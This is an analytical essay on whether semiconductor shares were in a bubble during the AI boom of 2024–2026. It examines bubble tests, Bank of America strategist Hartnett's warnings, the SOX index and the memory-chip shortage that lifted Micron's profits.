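Researchers who applied these tests to the AI boom have reached conflicting results. *Speculative bubbles in the recent AI boom* (2025), by Rerotlhe Basele and two of the test's inventors, Phillips and Shi, examined the Nasdaq and the "Magnificent Seven", the largest American technology companies. It found bubbles in the Nasdaq and in each of the seven except Apple between December 2022 and January 2025. Their *From Innovation to Speculation* (2026) again reported bubble signs in most of the seven, concentrated in a few companies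 such as Nvidia.

Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, think tests of this kind find too many bubbles because they assume constant volatility. When daily moves grow larger late in the sample, a few big gains can make b look reliably positive even if growth does not feed on itself. An older version of the test, which assumes constant volatility, labeled eleven of the twelve technology and chip companies they studied as explosive in 2022–2026. For 2018–2020, it labeled ten of the eleven companies with enough data as explosive. A test that is positive for nearly every company in both periods is of little use to investors.

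Their own version, which allows volatility to change, picked out only Tesla in the earlier period and six companies in the later one: Nvidia, TSMC, Broadcom, Micron, Alphabet and the software company Palantir. The explosive growth began in September 2025 for TSMC and October 2025 for Micron, and in both cases it continued to the end of their data. They found no explosive period for the Nasdaq as a whole between 2020 and 2026.

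These results are more believable than a finding of bubbles everywhere, but one false alarm among the twelve companies would be unsurprising, because Sarkar and Wells used a threshold that a price without explosive growth would cross about one time in ten. The end of an explosive period also need not be a crash. They date Nvidia's from November 2023 to September 2024, but in November 2024 the share price reached about $147, then a record and eight times its January 2023 level.

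Chen and colleagues agree with Sarkar and Wells about the Nasdaq. The standard test showed no explosive growth in the index between 2020 and 2025, even before they adjusted for technology. With the adjustment, now based on data from 2006 to 2019, prices in 2020–2025 averaged about 17% below the level implied by technology investment, productivity and patents.

This estimate is less reassuring for chip shares than it sounds, because technology investment includes company spending on servers and data centers, which is also the chip industry's revenue. If companies build too much, as Intel's customers did before 2001, the method counts the excess as a reason for higher share prices. Chen and colleagues do not claim the result proves there was no speculation.

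Chen and colleagues used data ending in December 2025, and Sarkar and Wells finished their paper two days before Hartnett's note. Their findings therefore concern the boom that preceded the spring rally of 2026. They found evidence of explosive growth in a few chip companies but little in the wider market.

### The chance of a crash implied for the SOX

Chip shares had met the conditions in *Bubbles for Fama* months before Hartnett wrote, according to an analysis of the S&P 500's industry groups by the research firm Ned Davis, which ThinkAdvisor (2025) reported in December. There had been only nine such cases since 1991, three of them in semiconductors. The technology sector as a whole did not qualify, because its two-year lead over the market had peaked at 69 points, according to the Barron's article *Chip Stocks Are In a Bubble. Here's More Good News*. Chip shares had returned 470% over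 five years, compared with more than 900% by March 2000.

The S&P group gives Nvidia much more weight than the SOX does, so the SOX needs its own calculation. It stood at about 4,900 in mid-May 2024. A level of about 11,800 two years later fits the 62% reading, the 70% gain since 30 March, and an average of about 6,500 between August and December 2025. That is a rise of about 141%. The S&P 500 gained roughly 42% over the same two years, so the lead of the SOX was

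141 − 42 ≈ 99 points

The SOX was also at roughly four times its level of five years earlier, so it easily met the five-year condition. It was almost exactly at the threshold for the two-year condition, and a 5% error in the estimated level would move its lead by 12 points either way.

The SOX's lead over the S&P 500 exceeds the threshold if chip companies are excluded from the S&P 500. They made up more than a fifth of the index by then, so the original comparison partly measures chip shares against themselves. If the chip companies in the S&P 500 rose as much as the SOX, ByteTree's totals imply that all the other companies together gained only about 27%, which is 114 percentage points less than the SOX.

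The study therefore implies about a 50% chance that chip shares would fall by at least 40% within two years. The 80% figure did not apply in May, because the SOX would have had to be about a fifth higher to outperform the market by 150 percentage points. A 40% fall from its 14 May level would have taken the index slightly below its 200-day average at the time.

The estimate of one in two is rough. Even if the 40 run-ups had been independent, the usual margin of error would put the true chance between 37% and 68%. The real range is wider because the 21 crashes came from only about eight periods, such as 1928–29 and 1999–2000. Chip shares are also more volatile than most and more often fall by 40% even without a run-up, so the rally raised their risk by less than the full jump from 14% to 53%.

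The rally's features point toward the higher end of the range. The SOX was back near 4,900 in mid-May 2025, so almost all of its two-year gain came in the second year. Its acceleration was about 140 points, above the average of 123 for run-ups that crashed.

The evidence on share issues is harder to apply. Fortune (2026) reported that Goldman Sachs expected companies to raise a record $225 billion from initial public offerings that year, largely because of SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic. The study counted new shares issued within the industry, but these three companies buy chips or computing power rather than make chips. Their planned offerings are a better sign of enthusiasm for AI than of the risk to chip companies.

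The two-year forecast window starts when the industry first qualifies. Based on Ned Davis's result, that was in December 2025 at the latest, so the window would end by December 2027. If it starts from the SOX's own lead in May 2026, it ends in May 2028. The SOX fell 21% in July 2026, which Vlastelica (2026) called its worst month since October 2008 in *Wall Street's favorite bet comes undone as chips whipsaw market*. That was about half the fall Greenwood and colleagues would count as a crash.

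## Earlier chip-share extremes and Hartnett's bubble tables, to 2025

Greenwood and colleagues measured run-ups by an industry's two-year gain, not by how far it stood above its 200-day average. Chip shares have stood far above their 200-day average before, including in 2024, when the AI boom was already under way.

### Readings of 60% in 1995, 2000 and 2024

On 14 June 2024, the chip companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium-sized and small American companies, closed 60% above their 200-day average. Christians (2024), in *Technology reaches one of the most overbought conditions in history*, found that the group had been that far above its average only two other times in sixty years, in July 1995 and February 2000.

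The first row below covers the S&P group. The other two use the SOX, starting from about 1,000 in the second half of February 2000 and about 5,500 in mid-June 2024.

| Reading of 60% | Next month | After six months | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1995 | Little change | Below its September 1995 high | Still below that high |
| February 2000 | Higher, peaking in March | Roughly level | At least 20% lower |
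| June 2024 | Slightly higher | About 9% lower | About 7% lower |

None of the three was a good time to buy and hold for a year, but the longer-term outcomes differed widely. The SOX fell 84% from its peak after 2000, while the downturn after 1995 was much shorter.

The 1995 rally had been unusually steady. The SOX closed at least 3% above its 50-day average for 143 trading days in a row, until that August, the longest such streak Bespoke (2024) found in the index's history. Then revenue from DRAM, the standard memory chip in computers, fell nearly 40% in 1996, according to *DRAM market down* (2002). This pulled worldwide chip sales down 7%, even though sales of all other chips grew 6%. Once the slump eased, the SOX recovered quickly, from the 180s in October 1996 to the 390s in August 1997, according to TraderFeed (2006).

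In 2024 the SOX kept rising until 10 July. By early August it had fallen about a quarter at closing prices, and nearly 30% from its intraday high to its intraday low. The chip companies in the S&P 500 returned 0.11% over the six months to 20 December, according to YCharts, so they had made up the whole loss. But SMH, a large VanEck chip fund, was still down 12% six months after a separate overbought signal that June, according to Stocktwits' *AI Mania Drives Large-Cap Chip ETF To Unusual Overbought Levels*.

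The SOX fell again, and further, in early 2025, when investors worried about cheap AI models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and then about President Trump's tariffs. At its April low it was about 40% below its July 2024 record. Greenwood and colleagues would count a fall of that size as a crash, but they used monthly returns, and the SOX rebounded before the end of April, so it lost only about a quarter on month-end prices. It took more than a year to pass its old record. On 5 December 2025 it stood at 7,294.84 in Nasdaq's official series, a third higher than in mid-June 2024.

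### The SOX was never near 60% in 2024

The June 2024 reading is for the S&P group, not the SOX, which is the index in Hartnett's comparison. On 7 March 2024 the SOX closed at about 5,160, 36% above its 200-day average of about 3,800. The average had risen by June because recent prices had replaced lower ones from 2023. To be 60% above even the March average, the SOX would have had to reach 6,080, and its highest close that year was about 5,900. In mid-June it was probably around 30% above its average.

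Most of the gap comes from Nvidia, which has far more weight in the S&P group than in the SOX and was already more than 90% above its own average in March. For example, if Nvidia were 90% above its average and all other chip companies were 30% above theirs, an index with half its weight in Nvidia would be 60% above its average, compared with only 35% for an index with 8% in Nvidia.

SMH, which limits its largest holdings as the SOX does, provides a check. *Now Could Be the Time to Buy These 2 ETFS* (2026), from Schaeffer's Investment Research, searched 34 sector funds for times when one had climbed to 50% above its 200-day average, and SMH first did so in May 2026. So the 2024 rally was extreme in one company and much less so in the industry, and the likely precedents for a SOX reading above 60% are 1995 and 2000.

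The same search found 16 earlier cases in other sectors. The funds lost 0.6% on average in the following month, but were up an average of about 15% after three months and 22% after six. After a year the average gain was 18%, the same as for a fund tracking the S&P 500. Only a third of the sector funds had beaten that fund, so a few large winners must have lifted the average.

These figures are mildly reassuring, but they are weak evidence about chips. The cases were all commodity funds, such as gold, silver and oil, except for solar companies in 2013 and retailers and regional banks in early 2021. They don't include the dot-com peak. Four of the 16 cases were less than a year old, so the one-year average covers only twelve.

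### Where later returns turn negative

A year after his June 2024 article, Christians tried to find when a high reading becomes dangerous. In *The overbought condition in technology suggests more upside* (2025), he tested the S&P 500's technology sector, which includes software and computer makers as well as chip companies. Returns were best, at an annualized 29%, when the sector was about 20% above its 200-day average. They weakened once the sector was 25% above that average and turned negative beyond 28%.

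An annualized return is what a gain would compound to if it continued for a year, not what an investor earned over that year. A gain of 0.1% a day annualizes to about 29% over 252 trading days, even if the sector stays that far from its average for only three weeks.

The result supports the idea that a high reading is a good sign up to a point and a bad one after it. The 28% threshold is much less certain. Christians chose it while looking for the best level at which to bet on a fall, and he used the same history to measure the returns. It must also rest on few independent episodes. In his 2024 article he had counted only 13 earlier occasions when the sector was at least 27% above its 200-day average and also well above its 20-day average. Seven of them came from the dot-com era, so the threshold may fit that boom and its collapse better than it fits others.

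The threshold also doesn't apply directly to chip shares, which are more volatile. If the technology sector's annual volatility is 25% and the SOX's is 35%, a reading of 28% for the sector corresponds to about 39% for the SOX. By this rough conversion, the SOX was just below the adjusted threshold in March 2024 and far above it in May 2026.

Some of the other statistics in these articles are weaker than they look. After 11 of the 13 earlier extremes, the technology sector showed a loss at some point in the next month. But if daily moves are independent and equally likely to be up or down, the chance of closing below the starting price at least once in 21 trading days is about

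1 − 1/√(π × 21) ≈ 88%

Eleven out of 13 is 85%, which is what chance alone would produce. The same applies to a more positive finding from 2025, that the sector had shown a gain at some point in the four months after each of its eleven rebounds from 15% below its average to 15% above it. Each case had about a 94% chance of a gain, so all eleven together had about an even chance, before allowing for the tendency of shares to rise.

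Signals based on falling prices did no better in this period. On 31 March 2025, after chip shares had spent 21 sessions below their 200-day average, Christians (2025), in *Are semiconductors flashing a warning that the AI-driven rally is over?*, warned of further losses. The S&P 1500 chip group had gained 336% in the two years to October 2024 and was now 23% below its peak. In 11 of 14 similar cases, it had fallen by another 10% or more within six months. It did so again within days, when the tariff news hit. But the SOX then rose by more than 70% from late April to 5 December, so anyone who had sold on the warning needed to buy back almost at once to benefit from the rise.

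By October SentimenTrader, the firm that publishes Christians' work, was treating very high optimism about SMH as a reason to buy. The fund had been higher a year after such signals 92% of the time, with a median gain of 36%. The mid-2024 signals were among the disappointing ones.

### Hartnett's warning of March 2024

Hartnett publicly cited the distance from the 200-day average at least two years before he compared the chip rally with 1720. In March 2024 he pointed out that the SOX was 36% above its 200-day average, according to Benzinga's *Semiconductor Mania Surges Past Dot-Com Bubble's Peak*. The index had gained 150% since October 2022 and had just closed above the S&P 500 for the first time.

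He also noted that American shares had risen 25% in five months, which had happened only ten times since the 1930s. Most of those surges began at the bottom of a recession, as in 1982 and 2009, but one came in January 1999. *Top In Already?* (2024) quotes him describing that date as the start of a bubble. The comparison with 1999 therefore suggested more gains before any collapse.

He advised "cynical bullishness", with investors keeping their shares until the day before the Federal Reserve began to cut interest rates and waiting for a sign of extreme euphoria, such as the S&P 500 trading at 25 times forward earnings instead of 23. InvestmentNews' *BofA data shows record weekly outflows for tech stocks* reported that he thought only a fall in employment could stop the market from rising. A month earlier, Bloomberg's *BofA's Hartnett Says Stock Rally Close to Triggering Sell Signal* (2024)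 quoted him explaining why he put little weight on how much investors already owned: "in bubbles, markets show little respect for positioning".

Strategists at JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs disagreed that prices were so stretched. They argued that the largest companies were much cheaper relative to their profits than the leaders of 2000 had been.

The S&P 500 gained 9% between the March note and 17 September 2024, the day before the Fed's first rate cut. The advice to stay invested had therefore worked for the market as a whole, but not for chip shares.

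| Date | SOX | Change since 7 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 May 2024 | 4,605 | −11% |
| 22 November 2024 | 4,956 | −4% |
| Late May 2025 | about 4,860 | −6% |
| 5 December 2025 | 7,295 | +41% |
| 4 December 2026 | 9,362 | +81% |

The 2024 levels come from YCharts' *PHLX Semiconductor Sector (^SOX)*, the May 2025 estimate from PortfoliosLab, and the last level from Ehsan (2026), in *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4% a Day After Topping*. A reader who avoided chip shares because of the 36% figure would have missed a gain of about 14% by the July 2024 high. That gain did not last, and in late May 2025 the SOX was still below its March 2024 level. By 2026 the missed gain was much larger, even after that year's falls.

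The early decline is also weak evidence for the measure because chip shares often fall by a tenth. Vivek Arya, Bank of America's semiconductor analyst, counted nine declines of more than 10% between the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 and July 2026, according to Webull's *Chip Stocks Are Having Their Worst Month Since 2008*. That is about one every five months, so almost any warning about the sector will soon seem correct.

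Hartnett's later warnings in 2024 also had mixed results. Two days after the rate cut, he again saw a risk of a bubble and recommended bonds and gold as protection, according to InvestmentNews' *Bubble risk in equities, buy bonds and gold says BofA* (2024). Gold had risen more than 60% by the end of 2025, three times as much as the S&P 500, while ten-year bonds lost value as their yields rose.

In December 2024, Hartnett thought shares would be at high risk of an "overshoot" if the S&P 500 approached 6,666, about 10% above its level at the time, in early 2025, according to Bloomberg's *BofA’s Hartnett Warns Froth Is Building in US Stocks, Crypto* (2024). The index instead peaked at 6,144 in February and then lost 19% by April.

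### The ten bubbles of September 2025

The study of ten equity bubbles that gave an average reading of 29% dates from the third week of September 2025. Catenaa's *US Magnificent 7 Stocks Bubble Is Still Growing* (2025) covered it on Friday 19 September, and Bloomberg's account mentions a fund manager survey that Bank of America had released that Tuesday. The S&P 500 closed that Friday at 6,664, two points below the level Hartnett had linked to an overshoot nine months earlier, but this time he recommended buying.

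Hartnett's team compared the average bubble at its end with the Magnificent Seven. The price-earnings ratios were trailing, meaning they used the past year's profits instead of forecasts.

| | Average of ten past bubbles | Magnificent Seven, September 2025 | Further price rise needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from the low | 244% | 223% | 6.5% |
| Trailing price-earnings ratio | 58 | 39 | 49% |
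| Distance from 200-day average | 29% | 20% | 7.5% |

The last column assumes that profits and the 200-day average stay the same. The team concluded that the seven had "more to go", but on two of its three measures, a rise of less than 8% would bring them to the average of the ten bubbles. Only the price-earnings ratio implied a large rise. Some of the ten must have peaked above the average and others below it, so the Magnificent Seven could rise past it, but they may also have already risen further than several of the bubbles did before collapsing.

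Hartnett noted that bubbles tend to be short and concentrated. In the six months to the 2000 peak, technology shares rose 61% while every other sector of the S&P 500 was down for the year. He suggested pairing the large technology companies with cheap, unpopular investments that might benefit from the economic growth a bubble brings, and named Brazil, Britain and energy companies.

That summer he had also used history to argue for further gains. In a remark that ugebrev.dk reproduced, he wrote that railroads had made up more than 60% of the American market's value in the late 1880s, and asked why the Magnificent Seven, then about a third of the S&P 500, couldn't reach the same share. This one precedent shows that such a share is possible, but not that it is likely.

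In April 2018, by contrast, Hartnett's team plotted bitcoin against the Mississippi bubble, the Dutch tulip craze and the American market of the 1920s, and concluded that the biggest bubble of all was popping. Blockworks, a cryptocurrency news outlet, reports in *BofA's blunder* that bitcoin fell by another 50% over the next nine months. It regained its previous peak within three years of setting it, and seven years after the comparison it was up more than 1,000%. The team was right about the fall but wrong to suggest that bitcoin would end as the Mississippi Company had.

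### From buying to taking profits

Eight months separate the table that supported buying from the one that supported caution.

| | September 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shares examined | Magnificent Seven | SOX |
| Distance from 200-day average | 20% | 62% |
| Average for past bubble peaks | 29% | 35% |
| Interest rates and inflation | Investors expected more rate cuts | Thirty-year yield above 5%, inflation at 3.8% |
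| Advice | Position for further gains | Take some profits in early June |

Hartnett applied the same rule both times: shares below the average for past bubbles have room to rise, and shares far above it do not. Switching from the Magnificent Seven to the SOX mattered less than it might seem, because the SOX itself was probably only a little more than 20% above its average in September 2025. Prices had since moved, and the outlook for interest rates had changed. In mid-2025 Hartnett expected falling rates to feed the boom, and he summed up his view as "bigger retail, bigger liquidity, bigger volatility, bigger bubble" in Bloomberg's *BofA’s Hartnett Renews Warnings on Bubble Risks for Stocks*. By May 2026 rising inflation had removed that support.

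The rule is still hard to defend as a guide to selling. In March 2024 the SOX reading was 36%, already above the 29% average, so the rule would have signaled the end of a bubble that lasted more than two years longer. Hartnett told investors at the time to hold on. The price-earnings ratio, which had been the strongest argument for buying in September, was also missing from the comparison published in May 2026.

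The September advice was right about the market's direction. The S&P 500 was about 9% higher on 4 December 2026, and the SOX nearly doubled between the note and mid-May. But most SOX companies were not in the Magnificent Seven, so an investor who followed the advice closely would have missed much of the chip rally.

Hartnett's optimism faded within weeks. Durden wrote in *Hartnett*, a post from late 2025, that Hartnett was growing more pessimistic about AI and thought it was nearly time to bet against AI companies' bonds. The Bull & Bear Indicator gave a sell signal in December, which Fortune reported on the 19th, with the S&P 500 less than 2% below its record. The signal applied to shares in general, and the S&P 500 gained about 8% over the following year. The signal came far too early for chip shares, as the SOX doubled between 5 December 2025 and its record close of 14,634.72 on 22 June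 2026.

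## The chip rally of spring 2026 and the dispute over profits

All of that doubling came after 30 March 2026, when the SOX hit its spring low, slightly below its level at the start of the year. By the end of May it was up 81% for the year. Most people agreed that chip companies were earning far more than before, but they disagreed about how long the profits would last and how much of them share prices already reflected.

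### From the March low to the end of May

The SOX fell more than 16% between its February high and the March low. It then rose for 18 trading days in a row, reaching 10,514 on Friday 24 April. StockCharts put the gain at 41% in four weeks. Some of the largest gains came from older companies. In the last of those four weeks, Intel had its best day since October 1987, and Texas Instruments, which sells many of its chips to makers of cars and industrial machines, had its best day since March 2000.

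| Date in 2026 | SOX |
|---|---|
| 30 March | Low for the spring |
| 24 April | 10,514, nearly 50% above the low |
| 8 May | Up 66% for the year, about 70% above the low |
| 27 May | Up 82% for the year, the best first 100 trading days on record |
| 29 May | Up 81% for the year, about 85% above the low |

The late May figures come from Nolan's *Party Like It's 1999, 1996 and 2007* (2026), except the 85%, which is an estimate from the other rows.

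In the week to 8 May, AMD and Intel each gained about 25% and Micron more than 37%, according to a CNBC report reproduced in Pension Pulse's *Let The Chips Fall Where They May*. Intel's shares had already more than doubled in April, their best month ever, and jumped again on reports that the company would make some of Apple's processors. Nvidia, which had led the AI boom since 2022, was up only 15% for the year. It makes up more than a tenth of the SOX, so it contributed about two of the 66 percentage points that the index had gained.

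The rally had short setbacks. Chip shares dropped about 4% on Monday 18 May, according to Nasdaq Dorsey Wright's *Contextualizing Downside in Semis* (2026), and kept falling the next day. But on 26 May Micron rose 18% by mid-morning. The day after, the South Korean memory maker SK Hynix passed $1 trillion in market value, as Samsung and Micron already had. SK Hynix traded in Seoul and was not in the SOX, so the American index reflected only part of the memory boom. South Korea's main share index had doubled since January.

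Some speculators were already leaving the rally in May. Investors withdrew $4.1 billion that month from a fund that aims for three times the daily move of chip shares, even though the fund returned 75.9%, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Bank of America told investors to 'take profits.'*

### Why chip shares rose

A war with Iran had pushed oil to about $100 a barrel, and shares first rose on hopes that the war would end. Goyder (2026), in *'Bubble' Signal Flagged by BofA as Tech Stocks, Volatility Soar*, linked the rapid gains in technology shares to easing geopolitical tension. Daily price moves fit this account. Advisor Perspectives reported that chip shares fell 2.9% on 7 May after discouraging news about Iran and recovered the next day on a strong jobs report and hopes of a peace deal.

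Relief can explain only the first part of the rally. A 19% rise was enough to undo the 16% fall in the spring slump, but by 8 May the SOX was roughly 40% above its February high. Investors must have come to value chip companies more than they had before the slump.

The main reason was a shortage of memory chips. Contract prices for ordinary DRAM rose 93% to 98% in the first quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ* (2026). The firm expected them to rise another 58% to 63% in the second quarter. Together, those increases would triple the price in six months. Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, told CNBC in March that important customers were getting only half to two-thirds of the memory they needed.

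Supply was short partly because memory makers had shifted production to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of DRAM that sit beside AI processors. HBM takes up more factory capacity than the same amount of ordinary DRAM, so the shift reduced total supply. Cloud companies then also began buying large amounts of ordinary memory because they were adding general-purpose servers to run AI models for customers. TrendForce found that contract prices for HBM declined in 2026. The sharp price increases were for ordinary memory, which is also used in laptops and phones.

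New factories could not relieve the shortage quickly. In Micron's *Fiscal Q2 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2026), Mehrotra said the company's first new plant in Idaho would produce its first wafers in mid-2027, and a plant in Singapore for NAND, the flash memory used for storage, would do so in the second half of 2028. He expected the industry to ship only a little over 20% more DRAM in 2026 than in 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that by June Micron was telling investors the shortage would last beyond 2027.

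AMD and Intel benefited from a different change, rising demand for ordinary processors (CPUs). Most AI calculation runs on graphics processors (GPUs), Nvidia's main business. But AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks step by step, also need many CPUs to coordinate the work. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* describes servers moving from about one CPU for every four GPUs toward one CPU per GPU. In early May AMD said it expected the market for server CPUs to grow 35% a year, almost twice the 18% it had forecast in November.

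Nearly all this demand depended on data-center spending by a few cloud companies. In April, Bank of America's chip analysts put the consensus forecast for that spending at $872 billion in 2027, up 16% from 2026 (Arya, Jang and Mani, 2026).

### How a shortage multiplies memory profits

A memory factory costs almost the same to run whatever its chips sell for. Suppose a chip costs $8 to make and sells for $10. If the price then rises by 60% twice, to $25.60, and the cost stays at $8, the profit per chip rises from $2 to $17.60.

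| | At first | After one rise | After two rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $10.00 | $16.00 | $25.60 |
| Cost | $8.00 | $8.00 | $8.00 |
| Profit | $2.00 | $8.00 | $17.60 |
| Profit margin | 20% | 50% | 69% |

The first rise quadruples the profit, and the second more than doubles it again. If costs and volumes stay the same,

percentage change in profit = percentage change in price / profit margin

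so a 60% price rise at a 20% margin adds 60 / 0.20, or 300%, to profit.

Micron's results followed this pattern closely. The first two rows below come from the accounts Micron (2026) published in March, and the third from those Micron (2026) published on 24 June. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Quarter ending | Revenue | Cost of goods sold | Gross margin | Net income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
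| 27 November 2025 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 56% | 5.2 |
| 26 February 2026 | 23.9 | 6.1 | 74% | 13.8 |
| 28 May 2026 | 41.5 | 6.4 | 85% | 28.2 |

Micron's revenue tripled in six months and its net income rose more than fivefold, while its cost of goods sold rose by 7%. The company was selling only slightly more memory. In the February quarter it shipped about 5% more DRAM than in the quarter before, at prices about 65% higher. In the May quarter DRAM prices rose by about another 60% and NAND prices by about 80%, according to *Micron postQ* (Ansari and Garg, 2026).

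By the same arithmetic, if the price of the chip in the example falls from $25.60 back to $10, a drop of 61%, the maker loses 89% of its profit. High margins give some protection against small price cuts. At an 80% margin, a 10% cut reduces profit by 12.5%, compared with 50% at a 20% margin. But prices also have much further to fall when margins are high. In a glut, competition pushes the price of memory toward the cost of making it, and by May that cost was only about 15% of what Micron charged.

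If Micron's prices had halved from the May quarter, with volumes and costs unchanged, its operating profit would have fallen by 62%, from $33.3 billion to $12.6 billion. That would still have been twice what it earned in the November quarter.

### The case that profits justified the rise

On 26 May Vivek Arya, the semiconductor analyst at Hartnett's bank, called the rally "earnings-led". The SOX was trading at 25.6 times forward earnings, about the same as at the start of the year and below earlier peaks near 30, according to Benzinga's *The AI Bubble That Isn't* (2026). The SOXX fund had gained roughly 80% over those months, so analysts must have raised their profit forecasts by about as much to keep the ratio steady. The distance from the 200-day average does not measure changes in those forecasts.

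Bank of America's estimates for the companies at the center of the rally varied widely.

| Company | Price / 2026 earnings | Price / 2027 earnings | Five-year average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micron | 8.8 | 6.9 | 10.1 |
| Nvidia | 25.2 | 17.5 | 33.6 |
| Broadcom | 32.8 | 21.7 | 20.5 |
| AMD | 64.6 | 36.3 | 30.2 |
| Intel | 108.3 | 76.7 | 24.9 |

Analysts' profit forecast for Micron was more plausible than the company's low ratio might suggest. Micron was worth between $800 billion and $1 trillion for most of May, so a ratio of 6.9 implies profits of $116 billion to $145 billion in 2027. In the quarter to 28 May it was already earning at a rate of $113 billion a year, and it expected about $35 billion in the following quarter, or $141 billion a year. Analysts had to assume that profits would hold up through 2027, but not that they would grow much after the summer of 2026.

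In mid-May, before those results came out, investors had Micron's March forecast of $33.5 billion in revenue for the quarter. The company beat that forecast by 24%, so those who bought Micron because they expected better results than forecast were right about the next few months.

SK Hynix's first-quarter results had provided earlier evidence. Sales almost tripled from a year earlier, and operating profit rose to five times its year-earlier level, reaching 37.6 trillion won ($25.4 billion). The Korea Times (2026) put the company's operating margin at 72%, compared with 58% for TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced processors. The profit was only 3% above the analysts' consensus cited in Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix posts fivefold profit surge in Q1, beats estimates*, so by April analysts' forecasts had largely caught up with the boom.

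Other defenders of the rally made the same argument. Denise Chisholm, a strategist at Fidelity, said the gains in Nvidia and Micron shares matched the companies' earnings growth. Phillips (2026), in *Strategist Defends Semiconductor Rally Despite Bubble Fears*, added that Cisco, the network-equipment maker that was briefly the world's most valuable company in 2000, had traded at more than 150 times earnings, while the leading chip companies of 2026 traded at 11 to 26 times forward earnings. The contrast is real, but Cisco is an extreme case. Intel's shares also collapsed, after peaking in 2000 at 48 times that year's profit.

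Chisholm also gave chip shares a 70% chance of beating the market over the next twelve months, based on past patterns. That number is hard to use without knowing how often chip shares beat the market in an ordinary year.

### How much of the rise came from profits?

Arya's comparison starts in January, but the rally started on 30 March, when the SOX was about 2% lower than at the start of the year. Profit forecasts had almost certainly risen in the meantime. Less than two weeks before the rally, Micron had told investors to expect 40% more revenue in the next quarter than in the last. So the index's forward price-earnings ratio was probably lower at the March low than in January, and part of the rally only returned it to its earlier level.

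For example, if forecasts had risen by 20% by the end of March, the ratio would have fallen from 25.6 to about 21. Its return to 25.6 would then account for a 22% rise in share prices, and higher forecasts for a further 51% (1.22 × 1.51 ≈ 1.85). On these assumptions, "earnings-led" is still a fair description, although investors had also become willing to pay more for each dollar of expected profit.

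The description fits some companies much better than others. Relative to forecast profits, Nvidia and Micron were cheaper than their own five-year averages, while AMD was 20% more expensive and Intel was three times as expensive. Investors in Intel were paying mainly for a recovery that had barely raised its profits.

AMD's value depended heavily on which forecast investors believed. Bank of America estimated that the market for data-center CPUs would grow 17% a year, from $27 billion in 2025 to $60 billion in 2030. That growth rate is close to AMD's forecast of November 2025 but about half the 35% AMD forecast in May 2026, which would bring the market to about $121 billion in 2030.

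The bank's analysts also used the PEG ratio, which divides the price-earnings ratio by the expected growth rate of earnings. Micron's was 6.9 / 170, or 0.04, and many investors regard anything below 1 as cheap. But the growth rate of 170% a year from 2025 to 2027 is high mostly because profits were low at the start, and Micron cannot keep multiplying its earnings by seven every two years. The PEG ratio makes a company look cheapest just after a sudden jump in profits, whether or not the jump lasts.

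### Peak profits and low price-earnings ratios

A low price-earnings ratio can be a warning when a company's profits rise and fall in long cycles. Suppose a memory-chip maker earns $12 a share in a boom, when its shares trade at $100, and $1 a share in a slump, when they trade at $50. The shares cost about 8 times earnings in the boom and 50 times in the slump. An investor who buys when the ratio is low will buy near the peak.

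Micron's earnings had grown so fast that its price-to-earnings ratio depended almost entirely on which quarter an investor considered normal. At a market value of $1 trillion, the company traded at about 9 times its annualized profit for the May quarter and 48 times that for the November quarter, six months earlier.

Investors knew about memory cycles, which is why they paid so little for each dollar of forecast earnings. If they would pay 15 times earnings for lasting profits, a ratio of 6.9 implies they expected only 46% of the 2027 profit to last. The share price already reflected a large fall in profits, but not a return to late-2025 levels.

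Memory makers argued that this cycle would be different because big customers were signing long contracts. Micron signed its first five-year agreement by March, and said that such agreements had specific commitments, unlike earlier long-term deals. These contracts could make profits steadier. How much they protect the seller depends on whether the terms hold when market prices fall far below the agreed ones, which gives customers a strong reason to renegotiate.

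There were also signs of the buying behavior that deepened the 2001 slump. TrendForce's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026) reported that some buyers of flash storage were restocking because they feared that data centers would take all the supply. Such orders make demand look stronger than it is, and they stop once buyers no longer fear a shortage. High prices were also driving customers away. The memory in some cheap consumer devices cost more than the devices sold for, and Micron expected sales of PCs and smartphones to fall by more than 10% in 2026, partly because of the shortage.

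The skeptics' best argument is the timing of new supply. Micron planned to spend more than $25 billion on plant and equipment in its 2026 financial year and considerably more in 2027, and its new factories were due to start production between mid-2027 and late 2028. Most of that supply would arrive just after the period covered by valuations based on 2027 profits. Jordan Klein, an analyst at Mizuho, told clients that investors make a lot of money from memory shares when companies can't add capacity fast enough, which implies that the gains end once companies can.

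### Could customers keep spending?

Chip companies' profits depended on their customers' spending, and Arya's team had noticed in April that forecasts of suppliers' sales did not match forecasts of cloud companies' spending. For every supplier to reach its expected 2027 sales, cloud companies would have to spend more than $1 trillion that year, at least 15% above the consensus of $872 billion. The analysts expected the gap to narrow, because forecasts of cloud spending had kept rising through 2025, and because governments, private projects and other companies accounted for 30% to 40% of AI spending.

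They were right about the forecasts. By July the bank expected cloud companies to spend $851 billion in 2026 and $1.15 trillion in 2027, Webull reported. This removed the mismatch, although the new figures were still forecasts. Some of the extra spending went to higher memory prices, so it bought less computing power than the totals suggest.

Even in that forecast, spending growth slows from 78% in 2026 to 35% in 2027. A supplier whose sales follow its customers' spending would grow less than half as fast in the second year, even if no customer cut its budget. If spending stopped growing, the supplier's sales would too, and investors who had bought its shares for growth would probably sell.

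Nolan, a longtime critic of easy credit, went further and argued that the profits were a product of the boom. In his view, the large technology companies were using their cash and their ability to borrow to finance an arms race, which inflated the earnings of everyone who supplied it. He may be right, and something similar happened to Intel's customers before 2001. But his argument doesn't help investors tell excessive spending from spending that will pay off, because both raise suppliers' profits at first.

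Lance Roberts, a portfolio strategist writing in Advisor Perspectives, thought that share prices already reflected 2026 profits and that buyers were paying for those of 2027 and 2028. He added that the shares that had fallen most in the early 2025 crash had since risen the most. From the April 2025 low, Micron had risen almost 1,000%, AMD about 450% and Nvidia 140%. Roberts concluded that the companies with the worst fundamentals were leading the rally. This was a reasonable criticism of Intel but wrong about Micron, whose profits were growing faster than those of almost any other large company.

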